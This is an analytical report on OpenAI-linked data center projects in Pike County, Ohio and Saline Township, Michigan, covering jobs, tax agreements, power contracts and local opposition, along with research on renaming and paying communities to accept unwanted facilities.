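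Related Digital's *Saline Township* forecasts more than 450 on-site jobs at a data center that will draw 1.4 GW, or about one job for every 3.1 MW. The ratio is one for every 3.2 MW in both Pike County and Effingham County. The three developers forecast nearly the same staffing per megawatt, so the figure of 2,500 jobs doesn't look inflated by the industry's standards. But all three ratios rest on forecasts, and the developers may have used the same rule of thumb.

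Ohio's data centers directly employed 17,300 permanent workers in 2024, according to WOUB, a public broadcaster in southeastern Ohio, so this project alone would raise that total by about 14%. A Chamber of Commerce report counted about 90,000 jobs by including more than permanent staff. Sean O'Leary, an economist at the left-leaning Ohio River Valley Institute, told WOUB that economic output is a poor guide to local benefit. He pointed to eight counties in the region where natural gas drilling greatly increased output but residents remained among the poorest in the country.

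The construction figure of 35,000 is harder to interpret because SoftBank's totals cover future phases and related parts of the project, Inside Climate News found. A poster at SB Energy's open house listed about 5,000 tradespeople, 400 planning and construction staff and 110 operators for the power plant alone. Subtracting the plant's 5,400 construction workers from 35,000 leaves about 29,600 for everything else, which roughly matches the 25,000 to 30,000 that the county's lawyer, John Oberle, has told residents to expect.

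Neither figure shows how many workers would be on site at once. If each of the 35,000 jobs lasts a year, the average over six years is about 5,800 workers at once. If most of the jobs last for the whole period, the workforce would exceed the county's population of about 27,000. In the second case, the county would need far more housing, road repairs and ambulances, so it should ask SB Energy for a monthly forecast of the workforce. In either case, few of the workers could be local. SB Energy's project has signed an agreement with a national group of building unions, and OpenAI says both companies will prioritize local workers.

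### What the county would receive

OpenAI and SB Energy have each promised $40 million for community projects. OpenAI says residents' priorities will shape how it spends its share, and that families in Pike County named childcare as one of them, according to Sataua. Childcare is a sensible choice for a project that will need many people on shifts, but OpenAI's $40 million has to last through a 20-year lease, an average of $2 million a year for childcare and everything else.

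Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) puts the whole package Pike County is negotiating at $3 billion to $4 billion. That is much more than the "hundreds of millions of dollars" in state and local taxes that OpenAI forecast in August for the life of the project.

Each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would make fixed payments to the county, schools and two townships. It would also pay $100 million when it finances each of the first, third and fifth buildings, provided a new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax. It would guarantee the county a minimum amount of sales tax for each operating building.

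Most of this money depends on how many buildings SB Energy finishes. The totals below are based on the term sheet's payment schedule and cover 15 years of operation.

| Buildings completed | In place of property tax | At financing | Sales tax guarantee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $1.5–2.25 billion | $3.3–4.05 billion |
| 5 | $526 million | $300 million | $441–662 million | About $1.3–1.5 billion |
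| 2 (roughly the first phase) | $282 million | $100 million | $176–265 million | About $560–650 million |
| None | $120 million | Nothing | Nothing | $120 million |

The $120 million in the last row is the most certain part of the package, because SB Energy would owe it whether or not any building opened. The sales tax guarantee, which makes up about half of the full package, is the least certain, because its conditions still depend on SB Energy's talks with the state. The two sides also have not agreed on yearly payments to a new community foundation.

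Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, told Inside Climate News that the county had asked what would happen if the project stopped being viable after 5, 10 or 12 years and left behind buildings that nobody could use. "We're trying to address that," he said. Under the term sheet, SB Energy would make yearly property tax payments for each "operational" building, so if OpenAI left in the eighth year and a building stood empty, SB Energy could argue that it owed nothing more for it. The final agreement could prevent this by requiring payments for every completed building, whether or not it is in use.

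Much also depends on OpenAI's ability to pay its rent. Nvidia guarantees part of the lease payments on the first nine buildings, according to Baxtel. If the buildings are about the same size, those nine account for the 4.25 GW that OpenAI says Nvidia's credit will support. For the other eight, SB Energy and its lenders would have to rely on OpenAI's revenue and investors. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, told Inside Climate News that the financing could become "a house of cards" if the project disappoints.

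### What say Pike County residents have had

President Trump announced the power plant in February, which surprised a local commissioner, according to the Ground News headline *Trump announces $33B power plant project for SE Ohio, surprising local commissioner*. The county began negotiating with SB Energy in July, four months after the groundbreaking ceremony.

The commissioners may not have had the power to refuse. The Guernsey County Commissioners' *GC Commissioners Data Center Press Release* (2026) explains that an Ohio county can't regulate land use countywide unless voters have approved zoning. Where they haven't, a landowner can sell to a data center developer without local permission. A county also has little control over federal land. The Pike County commissioners' best bargaining tool is probably the tax exemption that SB Energy wants.

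The county commissioners approved the non-binding term sheet on November 18. SB Energy and the county's lawyers had finished it at 1:30 that morning, and the commissioners had never seen the complete document before, Salley reported for the local outlet J News Network in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (2026). The public could comment six days later, when about 100 people filled the room. They talked about contaminated land, relatives who had died of cancer, letters from land buyers, water and noise, according to Salley's *Do our lives not matter?* (2026). Oberle told them that "nothing has been decided" and that the county wanted their comments. He also said the county had sent more than 28,000 postcards and that there had been 25 open houses.

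The comment session may still have been useful, even though holding it after the vote looks bad. The term sheet is not binding, and the county gets no money until it signs a final agreement, so it can still demand changes. In most of the other places where OpenAI plans to use a data center, residents have not been able to read a draft of the financial terms before their officials signed.

More than 100 people came to an open house about the power plant in July, and Inside Climate News saw no sign of organized opposition. Gina Doyle, a retired healthcare worker who opposes the project, said almost nobody else in the community was speaking out. She attributed this to loyalty to the uranium plant, where most families had worked or knew someone who did. The complaints in November may mean that opinion has shifted, or only that comment sessions attract people with complaints.

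Karl Brutsaert, who leads development for SB Energy, answered the doubts in July by saying the project would bring back jobs that southern Ohio lost when the uranium plant closed. To address worries about water, OpenAI has promised closed-loop cooling that uses much less than the plant did. That is a low standard, but OpenAI also says that everyday use should be similar to an office building's and that it will publish a forecast once the design is final. Its August promises don't cover contamination, which residents had the most personal stories about. The federal government is responsible for the cleanup and expects the project to speed it up.

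### The unfinished Ohio compact

By early December 2026, there was no sign of a finished Ohio Community Compact, which OpenAI had promised in August. Meanwhile, the county and SB Energy have reached a draft deal on many of the subjects such a compact would cover. Buckeye Country 105.5 reports that the draft includes commitments by SB Energy on jobs, quality of life, the environment, power use, roads and emergency services.

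This could make OpenAI's compact redundant unless it covers what OpenAI will control as the tenant. OpenAI will decide how hard to run the servers, when to replace them and whether to renew the lease, and SB Energy can't promise any of that on its own. An Ohio compact could cover reducing power use during a heat wave, hiring locally for hardware upgrades, and how much notice OpenAI would give before leaving.

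The county could also bring OpenAI into its own agreement. The term sheet defines "the Company" to include SB Energy and its tenants and operators. If the final agreement keeps this definition, some of its obligations would be written to cover OpenAI. But a contract normally binds only those who accept it, so the county should ask OpenAI to sign, or require SB Energy to put the same obligations in the leases.

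The leases may already make OpenAI pay much of the bill. Baxtel describes them as "triple-net", meaning the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. Under such a lease, SB Energy could probably charge OpenAI for what it pays the county, but the county could still demand payment only from SB Energy.

The county's term sheet, published about two weeks after OpenAI introduced the name "compute campuses", calls the project an "artificial intelligence data center campus".

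### How Saline Township's refusal became an approval

Saline Township is a farming community of fewer than 3,000 people near Ann Arbor. Related Digital is building three single-story halls there, each about 550,000 square feet, on 250 acres of former farmland. It calls the project "The Barn", after a red barn it is preserving by the entrance.

In September 2025, the township board refused to rezone the land. Related Digital sued, and the board reversed its decision. A Washtenaw County judge approved the settlement in late October, according to Gander Newsroom (2025). About a week later, OpenAI, Oracle and Related Digital announced that they were behind the project, Bridge Michigan reported, so residents may have argued about the rezoning without knowing for certain whose servers the buildings would hold.

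The lawsuit is a simpler explanation for the reversal than the one in CRE Daily's *Data Center Expansion Powers OpenAI And Oracle In Michigan*, which reports that recirculating cooling, money for farmland preservation and a promise not to strain local utilities "helped win over residents". A township of 3,000 can't easily pay for a long case against a large developer, and by settling it could at least negotiate some conditions. Residents also didn't seem won over. On December 1, dozens of them marched in downtown Saline with signs against "secret deals", according to Michigan Public's *Saline residents protest data center project, chant “no secret deals”* (2025).

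The settlement is a court order, so it binds the township as well as the developer. Supervisor Tom Hammond told residents in July 2026 that stopping the project would violate the order, but that the order also contained many protections for the township. Residents of Saline Township had elected officials who could refuse a data center and did, although the refusal lasted only a few weeks. Pike County may never have had such officials.

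### The contract with DTE

DTE Energy, the local utility, will supply 1.4 GW under a contract of more than 17 years, its first with a data center. Oracle will pay for all the energy, a large battery, the new transmission lines and a substation, according to Converge Digest.

Michigan's Public Service Commission approved the contract in December 2025 through an expedited process. Attorney General Dana Nessel has challenged the approval in the state Court of Appeals, according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*. Nessel argues that DTE blacked out so much of the contract that the public has no proof of the companies' claims. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that in April DTE and the developers repeated that the project would not raise existing customers' rates, and that the developers said Oracle's payment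 for the battery would save ratepayers money.

DTE and the developers could be right if DTE's existing plants have enough spare capacity throughout the 17-year contract and the contract requires Oracle to pay if it leaves early. Nessel objects that outsiders can't check such terms. In a full hearing, her office could have questioned DTE's witnesses and asked to see the hidden parts of the contract under a confidentiality order. Expedited approval saves the developer months, but a review of a few months would have been a small delay for a contract this long.

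### Water, land and local payments

Oracle expects the closed-loop cooling system to keep yearly water use comparable to an average office building's. In *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan* (Pitcock, 2025), Oracle says it will be the building's tenant and operator, so it will be responsible for keeping water use at that level.

The property covers 575 acres, and the developer has promised to keep more than half of it as farmland, woods, wetlands and open space. A conservation easement, which normally stops later owners from building, will protect 47.5 acres, about 15% of the 325 acres outside the project area. Unless the court order protects the rest as firmly, a later owner could ask the township to rezone it for a fourth building.

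Oracle also expects to provide about $8 million a year for schools and at least $1.6 million a year in township taxes, along with $14 million for emergency services, infrastructure and public spaces. In June 2026, the companies added a $10 million grant to expand the Saline Recreation Center, according to Oracle (2026).

### The tax vote and the protests of July 2026

The settlement required the township to grant the project a 12-year, 50% cut in property tax. The project was valued at $4.8 billion when the two sides agreed on this. By July its value had reached $43 billion, according to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026). The $16 billion that Related Digital raised is for construction, so servers probably account for much of the difference. At the new value, the tax break would have been worth $147 million a year, of which $105 million would have come out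 of state and local education funding.

Residents spoke against the project for almost two hours at a meeting in early July, and again on July 14. The board then obeyed the court but refused most of the request, granting the 50% cut only on the original $4.8 billion. That cut is worth roughly $16 million a year. The board also added a clawback that lets the township recover the money if Related Digital doesn't finish the data center or if the center closes within the 12 years.

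Kathleen Corless, a spokesperson for Related, replied that the company was "evaluating the validity of the Board's actions" and considered them inconsistent with the settlement. A judge may have to decide who is right, and about $130 million a year depends on the outcome. The board's reading is plausible if the settlement refers to the project as the developer first described it. Related has the better case if the order simply promises a 50% cut.

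On July 30, demonstrators gathered in Saline for a "Honk For Democracy" protest against The Barn. By then they had little chance of stopping the project. Related Digital and its investor Blackstone had said in April that major construction was well under way and on schedule, and they aim to finish in the last quarter of 2027. The protests may have influenced the tax vote, one of the few decisions the board still had to make.

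Michigan Public (2026) reported that banners on the construction fence read "Paying our own way on energy" and "Low water-use by design" above the logos of Related Digital, Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle pays for the power and runs the cooling system, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer, though a passerby could reasonably think that all three companies had made those commitments together.

### Whose promises reach a leased site

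| | Pike County | Saline Township |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | SB Energy | Related Digital |
| Operator | SB Energy | Oracle |
| OpenAI's role | Tenant | Oracle's customer |
| OpenAI's own promises | Its August principles, with an Ohio compact to follow | Its January promises for all Stargate sites |
| What binds the other companies | Ohio's utility rules so far; a county agreement is still in draft | A court order, the DTE contract and a conservation easement |
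| Local government's main power | Granting a tax exemption | Rezoning, until the lawsuit |
| Residents' position in late 2026 | They can still influence the final agreement | Construction is well advanced |

OpenAI has made more detailed promises in Pike County, but Saline Township has more commitments that a court could enforce. The township got its protections because it first said no and then had to settle in court. Pike County has taken a friendlier approach and may end up with more money, but it had no binding commitments from SB Energy by the end of November.

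OpenAI's January promise not to raise local electricity prices covers Saline Township, but it came three months after the settlement and about a month after the state approved the power contract, so it couldn't have affected either decision. If DTE's rates rose because of The Barn, residents could cite the promise on OpenAI's website, but any claim for money would depend on the contract with DTE, much of which they can't read.

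OpenAI could tell residents near each leased site which company is responsible for each promise made in OpenAI's name and which document they could use to enforce it, even without guaranteeing what Oracle or SB Energy does. A page listing these would have been more useful to Saline Township residents than the banners.

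## What studies show about renaming and paying for unwanted facilities

OpenAI has given its data centers a new name and promised Effingham County and Pike County community funds worth tens of millions of dollars. No published experiment seems to have tested the name "compute campus", but researchers have tested new names and payments for other things that people don't want near them, mainly treated sewage and nuclear waste.

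### First impressions and fuller knowledge

A pleasant word can improve people's opinion of something they know little about. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) asked 1,906 US residents to judge actions described in either agreeable or disagreeable terms. In one example, a woman works at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*). People judged the same action more favorably when they read the agreeable term. They considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and trusted speakers who used either kind far more than they trusted liars.

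Companies can benefit from euphemisms too. *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* describes an experiment with six scenarios about corporate conduct, in which euphemisms made both ethical and unethical practices more acceptable.

The effect gets weaker as people learn more. In the last of their four studies, Walker and colleagues found that the choice of words mattered less, though it still had some effect, for participants who were given factual details of the events. Someone who sees "compute campus" once in a headline is like the participants who got no details. A resident who has spent six months reading site plans knows much more than any participant did, so the name should affect that resident least.

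Walker told Kara-Yakoubian that the participants had no information about the speaker's biases or interests, but residents of Effingham County know that OpenAI chose the name and wants to build there. Walker later tested politically loaded terms on Democrats and Republicans in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (2023). People viewed speakers who used the other party's language as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, so the result may not apply directly. But if only a project's supporters come to say "compute campus", a county commissioner who uses the term could lose some trust among opponents.

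### Pure water and recycled water

Cities can treat sewage until the water is safe for irrigation or even drinking, but public disgust has stopped several projects. Duong, Saphores and Grant (2015), in *Attitudes Toward Wastewater Recycling*, described this water to 1,327 US households with one of two labels, chosen at random. People were significantly less willing to use "treated wastewater" than "recycled water" for uses like watering lawns and washing clothes.

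*Recycled or reclaimed?* (2020) reports an experiment with 1,264 people in which the odds of accepting direct use were 1.41 times as high for "recycled" water as for "reclaimed" water. If half of the people accepted "reclaimed" water, about 59% would accept "recycled" water. A nine-point gain is useful to a water utility, but where 70% of people oppose a data center, it would still leave support well short of a majority.

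*What's in a name?*, by Ellis, Savchenko and Messer, compared 21 names for treated wastewater that people could drink. The researchers asked 305 people at a farmers' market and a shopping mall in Delaware to rate six randomly selected names each, from 1 for least favorable to 5 for most favorable. They told everyone what the names were for.

| Name for the water | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Pure | 3.74 |
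| Pure Recycled | 3.11 |
| NEWater | 2.82 |
| Recycled | 2.39 |
| Reclaimed | 2.35 |
| Treated | 2.20 |
| Reused | 1.93 |

Names that suggested a good quality did best, and names for the treatment process did badly. The differences among the process names were not statistically significant, but fewer than 90 people rated each one, so the survey could easily have missed the smaller differences that the two larger experiments found.

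The ratings are also easy to overinterpret, because people were judging names, not deciding whether to drink the water. Someone could think "Pure" was the best of six names and still refuse to drink the water. Similarly, a resident might prefer the name "compute campus" to "data center" and still vote against the facility.

OpenAI's term is probably closer to "Recycled" than to "Pure". "Compute" describes what the buildings do, and "campus" suggests only a pleasant setting. A name that suggested something neighbors want, such as quiet, might do better in a survey, but residents could check whether it was accurate once the cooling fans were running.

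Ellis and colleagues then asked 907 people at a university event to rate the six most popular names, after offering about half of them a cup of the water. Of those offered a cup, 78% drank it, and on average they thought it tasted about as good as their usual water. "Eco-Friendly" averaged 3.89 among people offered water and 3.60 among the rest, while "Pure" averaged 3.76 in both groups. Experience with the water seems to have made one favorable claim more convincing, which gives some support to Allen Adamson's view that a new name should follow a better product. OpenAI could offer similar experience by paying for residents of a proposed host county to visit the Abilene data center and stand outside the fence at night.

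Singapore calls its reclaimed water NEWater and gets about 40% of its water supply from it. Officials also gave out bottles at community events so people could taste it. In Delaware, NEWater ranked twelfth of the 21 names tested. Americans may hear the name differently than Singaporeans do, but a name that ranked in the middle probably doesn't explain much of the program's success.

Opponents can choose names too. According to Lab Manager's *Toilet-to-Tap*, consumers quickly recognized "recycled" as a euphemism, and some called the technology "toilet to tap". The beef industry fared worse with a product it called "lean finely textured beef". Ellis and colleagues recount that news reports popularized the name "pink slime", and the product's price fell 42% between March and April 2012. The industry had used a technical term because it wasn't marketing the product to the public, and "compute"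 is also industry jargon.

Testing the name "compute campus" would be fairly cheap. A pollster could ask one random group about a "data center" and another about a "compute campus", then repeat the question after describing the site and naming the company. The pollster would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in opposition from 70% to 65%. If the difference disappeared after the description, that would mean the new name helps only until people learn about the project.

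### From sewage sludge to biosolids

In 1991 the Water Environment Federation, an association of sewage treatment professionals, adopted the name "biosolids" for sewage sludge treated so that farmers could spread it on their fields. The industry needed more land for the sludge because Congress had banned dumping it at sea from the end of that year. The EPA promoted the term and it became standard in the industry, but the agency's 1993 regulation still calls the material "sewage sludge".

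Opposition continued under the new name. In 2006, voters in Kern County, California, where Los Angeles was spreading much of its sludge, banned the practice by a large majority, though courts later blocked the ban. Maine banned sludge spreading in 2022 because of contamination with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

Opposition might have been even stronger under the old name, but there is no way to test that. Sludge also disgusts people in a way that data centers do not, so the sewage industry had more to gain from a new word. Still, "biosolids" caught on mainly among people who worked with the material, and it did little to protect the industry once farmers had a serious new reason to worry. "Compute campus" could likewise become normal in contracts and utility filings while neighbors keep saying "data center".

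### The Swiss nuclear waste surveys

The best-known evidence that payments can backfire comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. Switzerland was looking for a place to bury radioactive waste, and one candidate was the village of Wolfenschiessen. The economists asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8% said yes. When they added compensation for each resident to the question, 24.6% said yes, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013). In a second survey of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

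The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but the amount made no difference. When the economists offered more money to people who had refused the first sum, only one person accepted.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that the money displaced a sense of civic duty, which economists call crowding out. A villager might accept the repository because the country's waste has to go somewhere. Once money is offered, the villager is considering a deal, and turning down a deal doesn't feel selfish. The money can also look like a bribe and make accepting the repository shameful. Few respondents said they saw a large payment as a sign of greater danger, which would have been another possible explanation.

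A weakness of the study is that it asked the same people twice instead of randomly offering money to half of them. Some may have changed their answer because the second question made them think harder or suspect a trick. Respondents also knew that their answers would not bring them the waste or the money.

Real votes followed, and their results look quite different.

| Year | Who voted | Result |
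|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Wolfenschiessen | 63% in favor |
| 1995 | All of Nidwalden | 52.5% against |
| 2002, on a test tunnel only | All of Nidwalden | 57.5% against, with Wolfenschiessen in favor |
| 2011 | All of Nidwalden | Nearly 80% against |

The figures for the first two votes come from *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, and those for 2002 come from Nuclear Engineering International. A change in Swiss law had removed the canton's veto by the last vote, which World Nuclear News reported in *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*.

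Wolfenschiessen voted yes when offered a lot of money, but the canton voted no. Under the agreement, the village would have received 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for 40 years, and the canton's electric utility free power worth about the same, according to Année politique suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics. With roughly 2,000 people in the village and 36,000 in the canton, that was about 1,750 francs a year per villager but only about 100 francs per person across the canton.

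This shows that a large payment doesn't always turn a majority against a project, but it doesn't refute the surveys, since the village might have voted yes by a larger margin without the money. The form of the payment may have helped, because the survey question was about compensation for individuals, while the actual money would have gone to the village's budget and the utility.

Crowding out is probably a smaller danger for a data center than for a nuclear repository. A payment can displace civic duty only in people who would have accepted the project out of duty. About half of the villagers said they would accept the waste without payment, whereas most Americans already oppose a data center near them. A data center also serves a company's business, so its neighbors have less reason to feel they owe the country a sacrifice. The suspicion of bribery applies to data centers much more than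 crowding out does.

### The $10,000 offer in Pennsylvania

NorthPoint Development wants to build Project Hazelnut, a 15-building data center complex, on 1,280 acres near Interstate 81 in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania. Amazon would use it, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The township denied NorthPoint's land development application, and the company appealed in county court. In 2026, while the case was pending, NorthPoint announced a $30 million fund, partly to offset local increases in utility bills, the Dallas Post reported.

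The company later offered much more. Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household* describes a $165 million package. About $45 million of it would go to households, enough to give $10,000 each to 4,500 of them. NorthPoint wrote to every household about the offer in June, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). Residents could spend the money as they liked, but they would get it only when the first building received its occupancy certificate.

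Many residents rejected the offer. Herzlich (2026), in *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built*, cites interviews by the Wall Street Journal. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, said the money wouldn't cover the drop in his home's value. Ed Negra, also retired, thought the offer "works the opposite way" because people wondered whether the company was trying to bribe them. Other residents worried about noise, light and the jobs that AI might eliminate.

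A developer would have to answer Fasnacht's objection differently from Negra's. If a $200,000 house loses 5% of its value, the loss cancels out the whole payment, so a larger check or a guarantee of the home's value might persuade Fasnacht. But a larger check could make Negra more suspicious.

The offer looks more generous as compensation for electricity bills. Even if a family in Hazle paid the extra $16.40 a month from Zhou and colleagues' Texas model all year, $10,000 would cover it for about 50 years. Yet many people still refused, which suggests that bills were not their main concern or that they didn't expect to see the money.

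NorthPoint made its larger offer after the township had turned the company down, which probably hurt the offer because residents could easily see the money as payment for changing the township's answer. An offer written into the first application would look more like part of the project. Every eligible household would also get the same amount, although a family beside the site would hear far more noise than one several miles away.

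eNCA's *'I call it a bribe'* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes residents still rejecting the money in October. Nobody had received a check, because the first building did not exist. There seems to have been no poll or vote on the offer, so it is unclear how many people would have accepted. The AFP report features opponents from Eagle Rock Resort, a community with two golf courses and a few ski slopes. The average household in the township earns about $60,000 a year, so $10,000 is two months' income for many families. People who would quietly take the money are less likely to be quoted in the news.

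### Trump's advice to make deals

On October 21, President Trump told data center companies on Truth Social to "MAKE DEALS" with the towns that host them and to pay the community, individual residents or both, according to The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026). He wrote that data centers had gone from "highly unpopular" to "extremely popular" where companies struck a financial deal, as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump tells data center companies to make financial deals with local communities* (2026).

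EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Data Center Developers to Pay Host Communities* (2026) notes that Trump named no project and suggested no amount, timetable or eligibility rules. The day before, he had mentioned local teachers as possible recipients, and he may have been thinking of Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Spotlight PA reports that teachers received $50,000 bonuses from Meta. In Ellis County, Texas, Compass Datacenters paid $15 million for an animal shelter.

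Grateful teachers could well have become supporters, but nobody seems to have measured opinion in either place before and after the gifts. Gifts to places that already have a data center also can't show whether money would persuade a town that hasn't agreed to one. In Florida, the developers of Project Tango offered to hide their building behind a small forest, and the project failed anyway. Heatmap concluded from its November poll that larger payments would not win people over, which is also evidence against Trump's advice. But people may answer polls like this one, and the Swiss surveys, differently when they can actually have the money. Wolfenschiessen, where the payments were to last 40 years, is probably better support for Trump's advice than anything he cited.

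### Wind farms, community funds and an early say

Wind farms are a closer comparison than nuclear waste, because they are private projects that change a rural area for decades without the same fear of disaster. Developers in Britain commonly pay into local community funds, and the Scottish government recommends £5,000 a year per megawatt of onshore wind capacity. At that rate, a 3,200 MW site would pay £16 million a year, several times the $3.2 million a year that OpenAI's fund in Effingham County would average. A megawatt of wind capacity isn't equivalent to a megawatt of computing, and OpenAI will make much larger payments in place of property tax, but a county could still cite the Scottish figure in negotiations.

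Even an established system of funds doesn't remove the suspicion of bribery. *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes* (Cass and colleagues, 2010) describes how people in Britain could see the same kind of payment as a fair share of the benefits or as an attempt to buy their support. A standard rate may help, because a developer who pays what every other developer pays looks less like it is trying to buy a particular community's support.

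How a developer treats people during planning also seems to matter. In *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects*, Firestone, Hoen and colleagues (2018) analyzed a survey of 1,705 people living within five miles of US wind farms, focusing on residents who had known about the project before construction. Those who thought the developer had been open and that the community could influence the outcome had a more positive attitude toward the project. This held after the researchers accounted for people's views of wind energy and of how the turbines looked. Perceived openness was also the strongest predictor of whether people thought the process had been fair.

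The survey can't prove that openness caused the better attitudes. People who like the turbines may remember the developer more kindly, and developers may find it easier to be open where they are already welcome. Wind farms also pay rent to local landowners and don't raise the same worries about electricity bills as data centers do. But the result fits the complaints in Effingham County and Harwood, where residents were angry about both the projects and how late they had learned of them.

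The survey also suggests that holding earlier meetings may not be enough for OpenAI. Respondents reacted to whether the community could affect the outcome, and OpenAI's national compact gives residents no veto.
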